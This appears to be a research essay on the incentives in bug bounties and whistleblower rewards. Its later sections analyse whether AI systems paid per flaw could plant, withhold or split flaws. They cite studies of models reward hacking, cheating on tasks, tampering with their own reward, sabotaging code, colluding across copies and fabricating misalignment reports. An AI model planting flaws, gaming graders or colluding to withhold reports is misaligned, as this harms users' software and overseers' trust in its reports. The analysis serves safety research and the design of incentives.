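A hunter who has found a real flaw can make more money from it by holding the report until the reward rises or by passing one flaw off as several. Neither trick adds a flaw to the product, but withholding a report leaves the flaw open to attack for longer, so the product has more flaws in the meantime than it would with prompt reporting.

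### The decision to wait

Suppose a finder can report a flaw today for *b* or wait for a date when the reward will be *b*₁. Let *q* be the chance that somebody else reports the flaw first, and *r* the return the finder could earn on the money over the same period. Waiting pays when

(1 − *q*)*b*₁/(1 + *r*) > *b*.

If the reward never changes, this condition fails and the finder does best to report at once. Waiting needs a price that goes up.

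Say the reward is 1,000 today but 1,500 at a contest in six months, and *r* is 2%. Each rival has a 10% chance of finding and reporting the same flaw before the contest. Reporting today earns 1,000, and waiting is worth the following in today's money:

| Rivals | Chance that none reports first | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,471 |
| 1 | 90% | 1,324 |
| 3 | 73% | 1,072 |
| 4 | 66% | 965 |
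| 10 | 35% | 513 |

A finder with up to three rivals does better to wait, but with four it is better to report today. Waiting gains a lone finder 471, but it can cost the company far more. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw within six months, and an attack would do 100,000 of damage, the delay costs the company 5,000 on average.

The rivals in the table don't know about the flaw yet. Suppose instead that two finders already know about it and about each other. If both report today, each has an even chance of being first, worth 500. If both wait for the contest, that chance is worth 735. But either can collect the full 1,000 by reporting today while the other waits. Each therefore does better by reporting today, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both waited. Finders who trust each other, or perhaps identical copies of one AI system, could agree to wait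 for the larger reward.

The risk that a rival will report a flaw first also depends on whether finders tend to find the same flaws. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) considers security researcher Eric Rescorla's suggestion that flaws may turn up more or less at random. If a product has 1,000 equally obscure flaws and rivals report 20 of them in the next six months, the chance that they report any particular one is 2%. A price rise of just over 4% would then make waiting worthwhile. Ozment assumed instead that some flaws are easier to find than others, and noted that finders who use the same methods would also find the same flaws.

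Google's annual Pwnium contest gave hunters a reason to hold back their attacks, because it offered a large pool of prize money but required them to present on a single day at a security conference. Willis (2015) wrote for Google in *Pwnium V* that anyone who found a good enough attack would very likely keep it until the contest, leaving users at risk. Google replaced the contest with a year-round offer of up to $50,000. Willis gave no count of hoarded flaws, so this is evidence only of what Google expected hunters to do. Any price rise announced in advance gives hunters the same reason to wait, so a company should probably start paying the new price on the day it announces it.

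### Informants who get a share of the money

Some whistleblowers' rewards can grow as a fraud continues, even if the percentage they receive stays the same. The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when someone defrauds it. Under the U.S. Code, an informant normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. A longer fraud usually leaves more to recover, so informants have a reason to delay reporting it, much like the London officers who left a thief alone until he was worth £40.

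Suppose the government recovers $500,000 for each month a fraud has run and pays the informant 20%, so each month adds $100,000 to the award. The eleventh month raises the award by 10%, but the fifty-first raises it by only 2%, while the monthly risk of losing the whole award to a rival stays the same. The informant does best to report when the fraud is about 19 months old if that risk is 5%, or about 9 months old if it is 10%.

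Depoorter and De Mot (2004), in *Whistle Blowing*, modeled the Act formally and found this gap between private and public interests. When the award depends on the recovery, informants let frauds run longer than society would want. The Act counters this mainly through its first-to-file rule, under which only the government may bring a related case on the same underlying facts once somebody has sued. Courts must also generally dismiss a case if the allegations have already come out in the news or in a federal report, unless the informant was an original source of the information. An informant who waits can therefore lose the award if a colleague sues first or a journalist reports the fraud.

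Depoorter and De Mot thought this race could only partly solve the problem, because stigma and lost job prospects discourage people from entering it. If five colleagues know about a fraud and each has a 10% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. If fear for their careers cuts each person's chance to 2%, that falls to about 10%. The same fear gives the informant another reason to wait. Someone who expects to lose $1.5 million in future pay would need 15 months of fraud, at $100,000 a month, to break even.

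Courts can also pay less to people who delay reporting. In *Simmons v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland quoted Justice Department guidelines that favour a larger share for prompt reporting and a smaller one for substantial delay. Robert Simmons reported the suspected violations to the government six to nine months after learning of them, which the judge did not count as a delay. He received 18% of a $2.3 million settlement, near the bottom of the range, because he had contributed little after his first report.

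The range limits this penalty. When the government joins a case, delay can normally reduce an informant's share only from 25% to 15%. An informant whose delay increases the recovery by more than two-thirds therefore still receives more money. Informants who planned the fraud themselves can lose more of their share.

### The SEC's penalties for delay

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, pays informants up to 30% of the penalties it collects. Its rule on award sizes, eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award*, lets it reduce an award if the informant delayed unreasonably. Officials may consider whether the informant failed to take reasonable steps to report, came forward only after hearing of an investigation, or had a legitimate reason to wait. If the maximum award would be $5 million or less, informants normally get the full 30%, but unreasonable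 delay removes that presumption.

The SEC counts delays against whistleblowers when it sets their awards. In July 2026 it awarded about $3.5 million to someone who had waited at least 27 months, according to its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026). A year earlier, it counted delays of 20 and 23 months against two other informants, according to its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2025). Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in 2026* (2026), a review by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes prompt reporting as the clearest theme of the year's orders. But the SEC blacks out the percentages in its published orders, so someone deciding whether to wait another six months can't tell how much the delay would reduce their award.

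It can also be hard to say when a delay is unreasonable. Michael Bacon, once the chief security officer at Wells Fargo, warned managers there that staff were opening accounts without customers' permission. He left in 2014 and went to the authorities after the scandal broke in 2016. The SEC proposed to pay him $179.5 million, then lowered the amount to about $54.5 million, according to American Banker's *SEC slashed offer to Wells Fargo whistleblower by $125M*. In its order, the SEC faulted him for not coming to it for years while investors continued to lose money. The delay was probably not the main reason for the cut, since Constantine Cannon's *SEC Makes Another Round of Whistleblower Awards, Including a Whopping $53M Award* (2026) reports that the SEC dropped a payment based on another agency's recovery. But Bacon's lawyer complained that informants don't know whether they will be credited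 or penalized for going to their employer first.

The SEC's rules partly address late reporting. Constantine Cannon explains that someone who reports internally and then contacts the SEC within 120 days can get credit for information the company hands over as a result. This gives the employer a chance to act without letting the informant wait for years.

### Do informants wait for the money?

The SEC's orders show long delays but seldom explain them. The 27-month case is the most suggestive, because about a year of the delay came after the informant had learned of the reward programme and hired a lawyer. But the lawyer may have spent that year gathering evidence, or the informant may have been afraid of losing their job. The orders also cover only people who eventually reported and won an award.

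Scheetz and Wall (2019), in *Making Crime Pay*, tested the question more directly with two experiments and interviews. They found that people who knew more about the reward laws might report later. Managers in particular seemed willing to delay reporting while a fraud was too small to qualify for an award. Accountants were more cautious and tended to check first whether reporting internally had worked. Sixteen people said they would never report, apparently because they feared dismissal or retaliation.

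The answers were about imagined frauds, and a person facing a real one has more to lose. The study supports the idea that a threshold can encourage delay, but it can't show how many informants have let a fraud grow for the money. A smaller award for late reporting would give people like the sixteen another reason to keep quiet.

### Bounties that rise until someone reports

Some economists have proposed bounties that rise over time, because the price at which somebody reports a flaw carries information. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed using such a bounty to measure a product's "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. The reward starts low because a company that offers a high fixed reward may overpay for flaws that are easy to find. If nobody has claimed $1,000, the company can tell customers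 that breaking its product probably costs more than that.

Schechter saw that testers might hold out for a higher reward but expected competition to limit this. Suppose one tester can find a flaw for $300 and the next cheapest would need $500. The first can wait for the reward to rise above $300, but at $500 the second would compete for it. The company therefore pays up to $500, and the price is a better guide to the second tester's costs than to the first's.

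This makes the measurement less accurate as well as delaying the report. When the reward reaches $450 unclaimed, the company would advertise that the product costs at least $450 to break, although someone can break it for $300. With only one capable tester, the error could be much larger. Customers would be most overconfident about products that few people know how to test.

Ozment treated Schechter's scheme as an auction in which the price rises until a seller accepts it. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and, judging by the arithmetic, rises by $1 an hour. After two weeks without a report it reaches $436. Another day adds $24, but any report, even of an unrelated flaw, resets the reward to $100. A tester who would still accept $100 after a reset gains by waiting another day only if the chance of any report that day is below about 7%. The reset therefore puts pressure on testers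 to report sooner, even if nobody else is close to finding their flaw.

Testers could relieve that pressure by agreeing not to report until the price reached some minimum. To make this harder, Ozment proposed keeping the number of testers secret and letting them report anonymously, so that no group could be sure it included everyone or identify a member who broke the agreement. Ozment also warned against giving testers an official forum. A company can avoid the problem by keeping the reward constant once the product is on sale, but then it can't tell from an unclaimed reward of $250 whether a flaw would cost $300 or $30,000 to find.

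### One cause, several reports

Suppose twelve pages on a website use the same code to check who is logged in, and that code contains a mistake. A hunter who notices it can send one report, or twelve reports that each describe an attack on a different page. At 1,000 per report, sending twelve earns 12,000 for little extra work. All twelve attacks succeed, so a reviewer who only reproduces them will approve every report. The company pays twelve times for one repair and may conclude that its product is much less secure than it is.

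Paying per root cause removes most of the profit from splitting one flaw into several reports. A root cause is the underlying mistake behind one or more attacks. The company can check whether attacks share one by making the repair and then trying them all again. If one change stops them all, the company owes one reward. Rising bounties can offer partial protection without such a test. Ozment describes resetting the reward after every report because flaws may be related. A tester with two versions of the same flaw would then get $436 for the first and only about $100 for the second.

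The False Claims Act's first-to-file rule similarly depends on the underlying facts, so a second informant can't claim a share by relabeling the same fraud. The SEC may also treat several proceedings as one when they arise from the same facts. Because it pays a percentage of penalties, an informant gains nothing by splitting $10 million into ten parts.

If a developer pastes faulty code into twelve files, that is one mistake with twelve places to repair. A company that wants to save money could even blame twelve unrelated flaws on a single cause, such as poor training. Hunters need a definition they can check, and a count of separate repairs is easier to check than a count of mistakes.

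A strict rule can also lead hunters to withhold findings instead of splitting them. A hunter who gets nothing for the other eleven pages may report just one. If the company repairs only that page, the hunter can report the next one a month later as a new flaw. Paying a small supplement for every other affected page would help. At 50 a page, a complete report would earn 1,550, and the company would learn how far the problem extended before starting the repair. The hunter could still make more from a careless company by reporting the pages one at a time, but would risk losing 550 if its developers checked the shared code.

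### When the maker stops preventing flaws

People inside a company can profit from delay too. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a model of competition and cooperation in bug bounties, starts from the fact that a company's own search leaves fewer flaws for outsiders to find. It concludes that bounties can benefit companies that are inefficient at finding flaws themselves. Brodt worried that a company might choose to stay inefficient. An employee can face the same choice if the company pays a bonus for finding flaws after release but nothing extra for preventing them.

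Take a reviewer who reads other developers' code before release. Catching a flaw at that stage is part of the job, while reporting it a month later earns 200. The reviewer can let the flaw through and "discover" it afterwards. In the earlier condition for planting, *c* is now negative, because a careless review takes less effort than a careful one. If the saving is worth 50, neglect pays when

200 + 50 > *d*(200 + *F*).

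If a reviewer who gets caught loses only the bonus, even certain detection won't deter this, because the reviewer has still saved effort. With a penalty of 5,000, the company would have to catch about 5% of cases to deter it. That may be hard, because here too a deliberate lapse looks like an honest one.

Outside hunters make the trick less profitable, because one of them may report the flaw before the reviewer does. The company can also refuse to pay bonuses for flaws in code that the claimant wrote or reviewed, as Mozilla did with its bounty. Ozment mentions Schechter's more positive approach, in which the company uses incoming reports to judge its engineers' work and rewards quality. Engineers then gain from preventing flaws, though they have the same reason as Raymond Chen to dismiss valid reports.

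A company running a rising bounty might keep known flaws in reserve. When the reward gets too high, it could have a stand-in report one and collect the money on its behalf, which would reset the price. Ozment thought most companies would avoid this because each new report makes their product look less secure, but saw no effective defence against a company that had stopped caring about its reputation.

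## How an AI system paid per flaw could come to create or keep flaws

An AI system can write a program, review it and report its flaws within an hour, so one system can act as developer, reviewer and bug hunter. Whether a reward for finding flaws would lead it to create them depends on how the reward reaches it. During training, the reward is a score used to adjust the model. Once the model is in use, somebody can promise it money or something else it might want. In an ordinary bug bounty, the money goes to the people who run the system, not to the model.

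### Rewards during training

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model doesn't need to want the score or even know that it exists.

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, described a vacuum-cleaning agent scored on how much dirt it cleans up. They warned that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the textbook, which *Russell Norvig Chapter 02* summarises, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected and cleans it up again. The designers want a clean floor, but weighing dirt is easier than judging whether a floor is clean, much as counting rat tails was easier for Hanoi than counting live rats.

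Even a simple agent could learn to create the problems it is rewarded for fixing. Imagine a cleaning robot whose dust bag sometimes splits when it bumps into a table leg. On those days it cleans the same dirt twice and gets a higher score, so training makes whatever it did beforehand more likely, including the bump. After enough rounds, the robot hits the table leg every day. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) tells a similar story about a dog that got a steak for rescuing a child from a river and then began pushing children in. That story may be no truer than the one about Delhi's cobras, but an animal could learn the habit without understanding why people reward it.

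The same can happen with code. Suppose a model writes a program, reviews it, and scores one point for each real flaw it reports. Its programs contain 0.5 flaws on average when it writes carefully and 2 when it writes carelessly, and its reviews catch half of them. Careful work then earns 0.25 points and careless work earns 1, a gap *G* of 0.75. If *u* is the chance that the model writes carelessly, a simple form of reinforcement learning raises ln(*u*/(1 − *u*)), the log-odds of carelessness, by an average of

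*ηu*(1 − *u*)*G*

at each update, where *η* is the size of the training step. With *η* set to 1, it takes about 35 updates for *u* to rise from 10% to 90%. Starting from 1%, it takes about 160. If the model never writes carelessly, *u* stays at zero, because training can only strengthen something that happens at least occasionally. But every model makes some mistakes, so this loop would have something to start from. A deliberate plan to plant flaws is much rarer to begin with, and training might never come across one.

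When one score covers both writing and reviewing code, an AI system can gain by adding a flaw and then reporting it. Potential-based rewards would remove this gain because they depend on the net change in the state of the code.

Real systems do learn habits like this. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes a boat-racing game in which developers rewarded an AI agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored boats that followed the course.

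Further training doesn't necessarily correct such a habit. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests on text versions of small puzzles in which the visible score differs from what the designers want. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on strategies that scored well early on, before they found the safe one. Giving them more history or prompting them to explore did not fix this. The same tendency could help if honest review is rewarded first, since the model might then never discover that careless writing is rewarded too.

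When training rewards cheating, the cheating can also spread to other tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes training a model on 80 real training tasks. These were chosen because earlier models had cheated on them or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing nearly as severe. Anthropic did not describe the 80 tasks individually, so the experiment can't show what rewarding planted flaws in particular would do. It does suggest that the harm might extend beyond buggy code.

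### Promises to a model in use

Training scores no longer change a model after its training ends, so a promised payment can affect what the model does only if the model takes the promise into account. Planting a flaw makes sense for the model only if it has a goal that the payment would serve, connects the planted flaw with a later report, and expects the payer to pay.

Many models may not want such a payment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for a model that acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score on the current task, and argues that several related motives are at least as plausible. A model that cares only about its current score has no use for a payment next month, but a model with a longer-term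 goal, such as running more copies of itself or funding a cause, might.

Memory matters less if the model writes and reviews the code in one session. If the review happens a week later, the model needs notes or a good chance of spotting the flaw again. Withholding a known flaw is harder without memory, because the model gains nothing unless a later copy finds the flaw again when the reward is higher.

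Trust changes the arithmetic as well. If the model thinks the payer will keep the promise with probability *t*, a reward of *b* is worth only *tb* to it. Planting then beats doing nothing when

*tb* − *c* > *d*(*tb* + *F*).

Suppose planting a flaw takes almost no effort, the reward is 1,000 and the penalty is equivalent to losing 9,000. A model that fully trusts the payer would plant a flaw if the chance of its being traced were below 10%. If the model expected only a 20% chance of payment, the chance of tracing would have to be below about 2%. Earning a model's trust therefore makes both honest reports and planted flaws more attractive to it.

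The penalty for planting a flaw is less clear. A developer can cancel the promised payment or retrain the model, but retraining won't deter a model that doesn't mind it. A misaligned model that wants to keep its goals has much more to lose, because a planted flaw traced to it would give the developer a good reason to change those goals. The long-term goals that make a model responsive to promises may therefore also make it easier to deter.

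A model also can't wait forever to report a flaw, because its developer may replace it. If there is a 40% chance that a successor reports the flaw first, the reward has to rise by more than two-thirds for waiting to be worthwhile, unless the model counts its successor's reward as its own.

### A $100 prize for admitting misalignment

In May 2025, Kathleen Finlinson and Ben West made a real offer of this kind, inviting models from several companies to report their own misalignment for a share of $100. Models with more important and convincing evidence would get larger shares. Each model answered five times, saying whether it was misaligned and, if so, giving evidence and saying how it wanted its money spent.

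Two of Google's Gemini models claimed a share of the money, Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in one. Finlinson and West judged all six reports valid but fairly minor, and split the money equally, at about $17 per report. Gemini 2.0 Flash had reported that people could prompt it to produce biased content, and asked for computing time to test itself for bias. The organisers ran a standard stereotyping test, on which it scored 68, where 50 means no bias. Three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and the organisers donated to it.

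As evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited made-up facts, an ability to write propaganda, and its response to the offer itself. It described wanting the bounty as "a subtle form" of scheming and gave the organisers' message as an example of a prompt that would trigger the behaviour. The organisers had paid for either a problem their offer had created or a fabricated report, and nobody could tell which from the answer alone.

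Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 claimed nothing and said that the offer gave it a reason to fabricate misalignment. Claude Opus 4 mentioned possible limitations, mistakes and biases but called them imperfections rather than misalignment. The prize therefore partly rewarded models for defining misalignment broadly.

The money may not have influenced the answers. In trial runs, Finlinson and West told the models that it was a test and nobody would pay, and the models seemed to behave much the same. With five answers per model, a modest effect would have been easy to miss. The tournament shows that models understand the incentive to fabricate, but not whether any of them acted on it. The models also had no code to edit, so they had no chance to plant flaws.

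A larger programme would have a more basic problem, because paying only models that admit to being misaligned makes it profitable to look misaligned. Suppose 50 of 1,000 model versions are misaligned and 60% of those admit it. If 10% of the other 950 also say they are misaligned, the programme pays for 30 true admissions and 95 false ones, so about three-quarters of the money goes to models that aren't misaligned.

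Selection could then make misalignment more common. If developers built their next models from the 125 versions that earned a payment, 24% of the new starting group would be misaligned, compared with 5% of the original one. This could happen by accident if somebody collected successful bounty reports as training examples, or if a company kept the versions whose reports had earned the most.

Rewarding a model for reporting flaws that people can check reduces its incentive to create or keep flaws, because an aligned model can earn the same reward as a misaligned one. Some of the incentive remains if the flaws are in the model's own behaviour, since a model with more flaws would still have more to report.

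### Confessions with a separate score

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that rewards admissions while avoiding part of this problem. After the model answers a user, a second message prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed and explain whether it followed them. A separate grader scores this confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the score for the main answer.

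In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way broke its instructions without confessing in only 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. Asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write the required number after each sentence, even when the sentence was a different length. The grader of the main answers increasingly accepted these false counts. An equally weak grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted almost every failure.

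In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might cheat on a task but then confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward. If it then denies cheating, the denial might also fool the grader half the time. But a model that cheated can easily show how it did so, and if the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

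Confession training has been compared to a tip line on which a model can turn itself in and keep what it gained from misbehaving. The training could therefore share the weakness Landes and Posner saw in letting thieves claim the reward for their own thefts. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of true admissions but only 80% of true statements that nothing went wrong. A model would then earn a higher confession score, on average, by misbehaving and then admitting it.

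OpenAI guards against this by using the confession score to adjust only how the model confesses. Training therefore doesn't directly strengthen the misbehaviour that made the confession easy. Developers could likewise use the score for finding flaws to train the model's reviews but not its coding. This should break the loop in the earlier example, though perhaps not completely, because the same network does both jobs and training one can affect the other.

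Confessions may also become less reliable as models improve. An admission is easy to check because the model points to what it did wrong, but a denial can be as hard to check as the original answer. A model that could predict which denials its grader would accept might therefore learn to make them. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly only to what people think to ask about. In one test, confessions seemed to get worse after training, mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

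In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of cheating. Among other things, the model kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding unnecessary disclaimers and caveats. These resemble fabricated reports, since each one signals a problem that may not exist. Anthropic published few details of how it scored honesty, so it is hard to say why its reward led to padding when OpenAI's apparently did not. OpenAI's grader checks whether each admission is accurate, which may explain the difference.

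### Payments to the people who run it

When the bounty goes to a person who runs an AI system, the model's own goals matter little, because the operator chooses the model, tells it where to search and decides which reports to send. An operator who wants to cheat can plant a flaw or instruct the model to plant one, and courts and bounty platforms can punish the operator as they would any other person.

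People respond to these payments. Google raised its bug bounties in July 2024, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that Google then received more high-value reports. The study covers human bug hunters, but people who run AI systems for profit probably respond to higher payments too.

Operators could also encourage planting without meaning to. Suppose one AI system only searches for flaws, while another also contributes code to open-source projects and sometimes reports mistakes in its own contributions. The second collects more bounties, so operators switch to it. Its developer then trains the next version on its most profitable sessions. This turns payments to operators into a training reward, and the developer unintentionally trains the model, in part, to code carelessly.

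A company that sells both an AI coding assistant and an AI security reviewer has a related conflict of interest. If it charges for each flaw the reviewer finds, it earns less when the assistant makes fewer mistakes.

### AI systems and human finders compared

In the planting condition, *s* − *c* > *d*(*b* + *F*), AI changes every term except the reward. The most obvious change is that planting gets cheaper, but leaving out a line of code costs a human developer almost nothing either. Searching gets cheaper too, which makes planting less tempting to a finder that can do only one or the other. With a reward of 1,000 and no penalty, some invented costs give these tracing probabilities, above which planting stops paying:

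| Finder | Cost of finding a flaw | Cost of planting one | If it must choose | If it can do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 400 | 50 | 35% | 95% |
| AI, many real flaws left | 40 | 1 | 3.9% | 99.9% |
| AI, few real flaws left | 700 | 1 | 69.9% | 99.9% |

An AI system seldom has to choose between searching for real flaws and planting new ones, because its operator can start another copy. Low search costs therefore give little protection against planting if planted flaws still earn money, and they cause the easy real flaws to run out sooner.

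Collusion is also simpler when one copy of a model writes the code and another reviews it, because the copies have no payment to hide and, unlike human accomplices, nothing to quarrel over. But a developer can question thousands of copies about what they would do, and will learn of the scheme if even one reveals it.

Copies of an AI system may not compete with each other as human bug hunters do. If they are trying to maximize their combined reward, they have no reason to race to report a flaw when the payment for it is about to rise. Even copies that are each trying to maximize only their own reward might wait, because identical models with identical information tend to make the same choice, so no copy can count on being the only one to report early. A company could restore the competition by having another developer's model search the same code.

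AI systems could be at the greatest disadvantage in the probability that a flaw is traced back to them. Their developers can keep complete logs of what the systems read, wrote and ran, which may help to show where a flaw came from. Developers can also rerun the same session. Anthropic has been doing this to investigate incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its researchers change one part of the situation at a time and sample new responses to see what made the difference.

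To investigate a suspicious flaw, a company could rerun the coding session that produced it, 200 times with the bounty on offer and 200 times without. If the flaw appeared 30 times with the bounty and 12 times without it, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. A human developer's session can't be rerun this way. The method works less well if the model can tell a rerun from the original, or if the session depended on websites that have since changed. It may also miss a habit the model learned in training, because the habit would appear with or without a bounty.

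Companies can prevent a model from planting flaws by paying only for those in frozen code, a copy saved before the model could edit it. But an earlier version of the same model may have written that code, and the model can still withhold flaws it finds. This rule also excludes new code, where many of the easiest flaws to find are.

Penalties are harder to compare. An AI system has no salary to lose, but its developer can delete it or undo part of its training, which a company can't do to a dishonest employee. Whether the prospect of this deters a model depends on the model's goals.

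### A model trained to inject bugs

In the closest existing experiment, Wei, Sun and colleagues (*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding it both for creating bugs and for repairing them. The model worked in isolated copies of real software projects. In one role it added a bug, and automatic checks confirmed that the bug broke something. In the other it tried to repair the bug, typically in eight separate attempts.

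A repair attempt earns +1 if it passes all the tests and −1 if it doesn't. The injector loses a full point if its bug fails the checks. If a fraction *v* of repair attempts succeed, and *v* is neither 0 nor 1, the injector earns

1 − (1 + *α*)*v*,

where *α* was 0.8. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the injector earns −*α*. The two roles therefore want different things:

| Successful repairs out of eight | Injector's reward | Average repair reward |
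|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −0.58 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.80 | 1.00 |

This rewards bugs that are hard but not impossible to repair. A reward for finding flaws instead encourages a planter to create ones that are easy to find. It also gives the planter and the finder a shared interest, whereas the injector here usually does worse when repairs succeed.

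The training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. The model did better than one trained on issues that people had written or selected. Rewarding the injector for any valid bug, however hard it was to repair, worked nearly as well. But when Wei and colleagues trained the model only to inject bugs, it got worse at repairing software.

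Wei and colleagues also found that when they simply told the model to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes. More detailed instructions produced more substantial bugs. Models can evidently create real flaws in large numbers when asked. But the researchers measured how well the trained model repaired software, not whether it began adding bugs to other people's code unasked.

They showed in theory that a capable enough injector could collect its reward without teaching the repairer anything useful. They therefore recommend basing the bugs on a wide range of real code and stopping well before the injector has fully optimised its strategy. This is sensible in a laboratory, but the organisers of a bug bounty can't stop its finders from improving.

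### How often models game scored tasks

Other experiments measure whether models pursue a score in ways their users would not accept. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents tasks in ten categories, most of which included a clue to a forbidden shortcut. In one task, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and the picture's metadata pointed to a file containing the answer. The agent was counted as cheating if it tried to open the file, but not if it only noticed the clue.

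Average cheating scores across the categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it, and agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next step. On a matched set of tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer models and used fewer of those they found.

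A model's cheating rate in one category of task is a poor guide to its rate in another. GPT-6 Sol's rate averaged 72% overall, and it cheated in every creative-writing task, but it never looked for the existing solution in the software tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for it in 68% of them. The software a model runs in also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases in its maker's own software and in 97% in a general-purpose alternative.

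Rates are much lower in tests not designed to tempt the agents in this way. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave fourteen models long engineering tasks and found attempts to exploit the task or its grader in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. The grader used its own untouched copy of the code, so tampering never raised a score. Eight attempts to exploit weaknesses in the tasks earned some credit before the researchers reset those scores to zero. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from zero for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

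Most of these shortcuts leave the user with worthless work but don't damage anything the user already had. Planting a flaw makes the user's product worse, and a model that would read a forbidden answer might not go that far. But planting flaws can't be ruled out, because Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that leading models sometimes sabotaged code in test scenarios. Those models weren't rewarded for each flaw, so the finding is weak evidence of what a bounty would add.

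### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have paid a model, or rewarded it in training, for each flaw it reported in code that it could also edit. In the self-play study, the model was asked to create the bugs. The $100 tournament involved no code, and the cheating tests offered no reward for creating a problem.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run in an isolated copy of a software project. Each model would first add a feature and later review the whole project. Researchers would seed the project with known flaws, like the artificial bugs that Gersbach and colleagues propose, so that honest search had something to find. They would then assign the tasks at random to one of these groups:

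| Group | Reward |
|---|---|
| No bounty | The same fixed amount for every task |
| Open bounty | A payment for each real flaw, including flaws in the new feature |
| Frozen-code bounty | A payment for each real flaw in the code as it stood before the task |

The models would have to be told about the reward before they start coding. Independent reviewers who don't know which group a task belongs to would count the flaws in each new feature. If the open bounty leads the models to plant flaws, features in that group should contain more flaws than those in either of the other groups, and the models should be unusually good at finding the extra ones. If the models don't report the extra flaws, it is more likely that the offer distracted them.

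Small effects would take many tasks to detect. If 10% of new features normally contain a flaw, about 700 tasks per group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 15%, but detecting a rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000 per group. An experiment that size would be far too large for human developers but feasible with AI systems.

Researchers should run the experiment once with a promised payment and once with the reward built into training, because a model that ignores promises could still learn through training to code carelessly and then find the flaws in review. After the training version, they could use the method of Højmark and colleagues, who compare models given contrasting beliefs about what earns a reward. If the model keeps writing flawed code when told that the bounty has ended, training has given it a habit, but if it stops, it was probably writing flawed code to earn the reward.

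Withholding needs a separate test. Researchers could let a model keep notes between sessions, tell it that the reward will double next week, and count how many of the seeded flaws it finds but doesn't report. They would need a control group with a constant reward, since models also fail to report flaws for other reasons. They could also vary the number of copies and tell some of them that a rival company's model is searching the same code, which would show whether copies of one model compete with each other.

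## Checking where a flaw came from and taking payments back

A company can make planting flaws unprofitable by tracing more of them or by taking more money from the planters it catches. Before trying either, it can refuse to pay people who could have planted the flaw.

### Who may not claim

Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* does not pay anyone who wrote the faulty code or helped contribute it to the project. It also excludes employees, contractors and anyone else with a business relationship with Mozilla. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* also excludes people who reviewed the code. Volunteers can still claim for flaws in parts of Firefox they didn't work on, which is useful because they know the browser well.

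The rules on authors and reviewers stop volunteers from collecting rewards under their own names for flaws they added or deliberately let through. Mozilla also excludes employees, who may know of flaws from internal discussions even if they never touched the code. But none of these rules covers an accomplice who reports the flaw for someone else, because the accomplice didn't write or review the code and has no contract with Mozilla. Mozilla also sometimes pays people for flaws they didn't find themselves, for example when they come across an attack already in use. It has good reason to want those reports, but an unskilled accomplice could use the exception to explain how they knew about a flaw.

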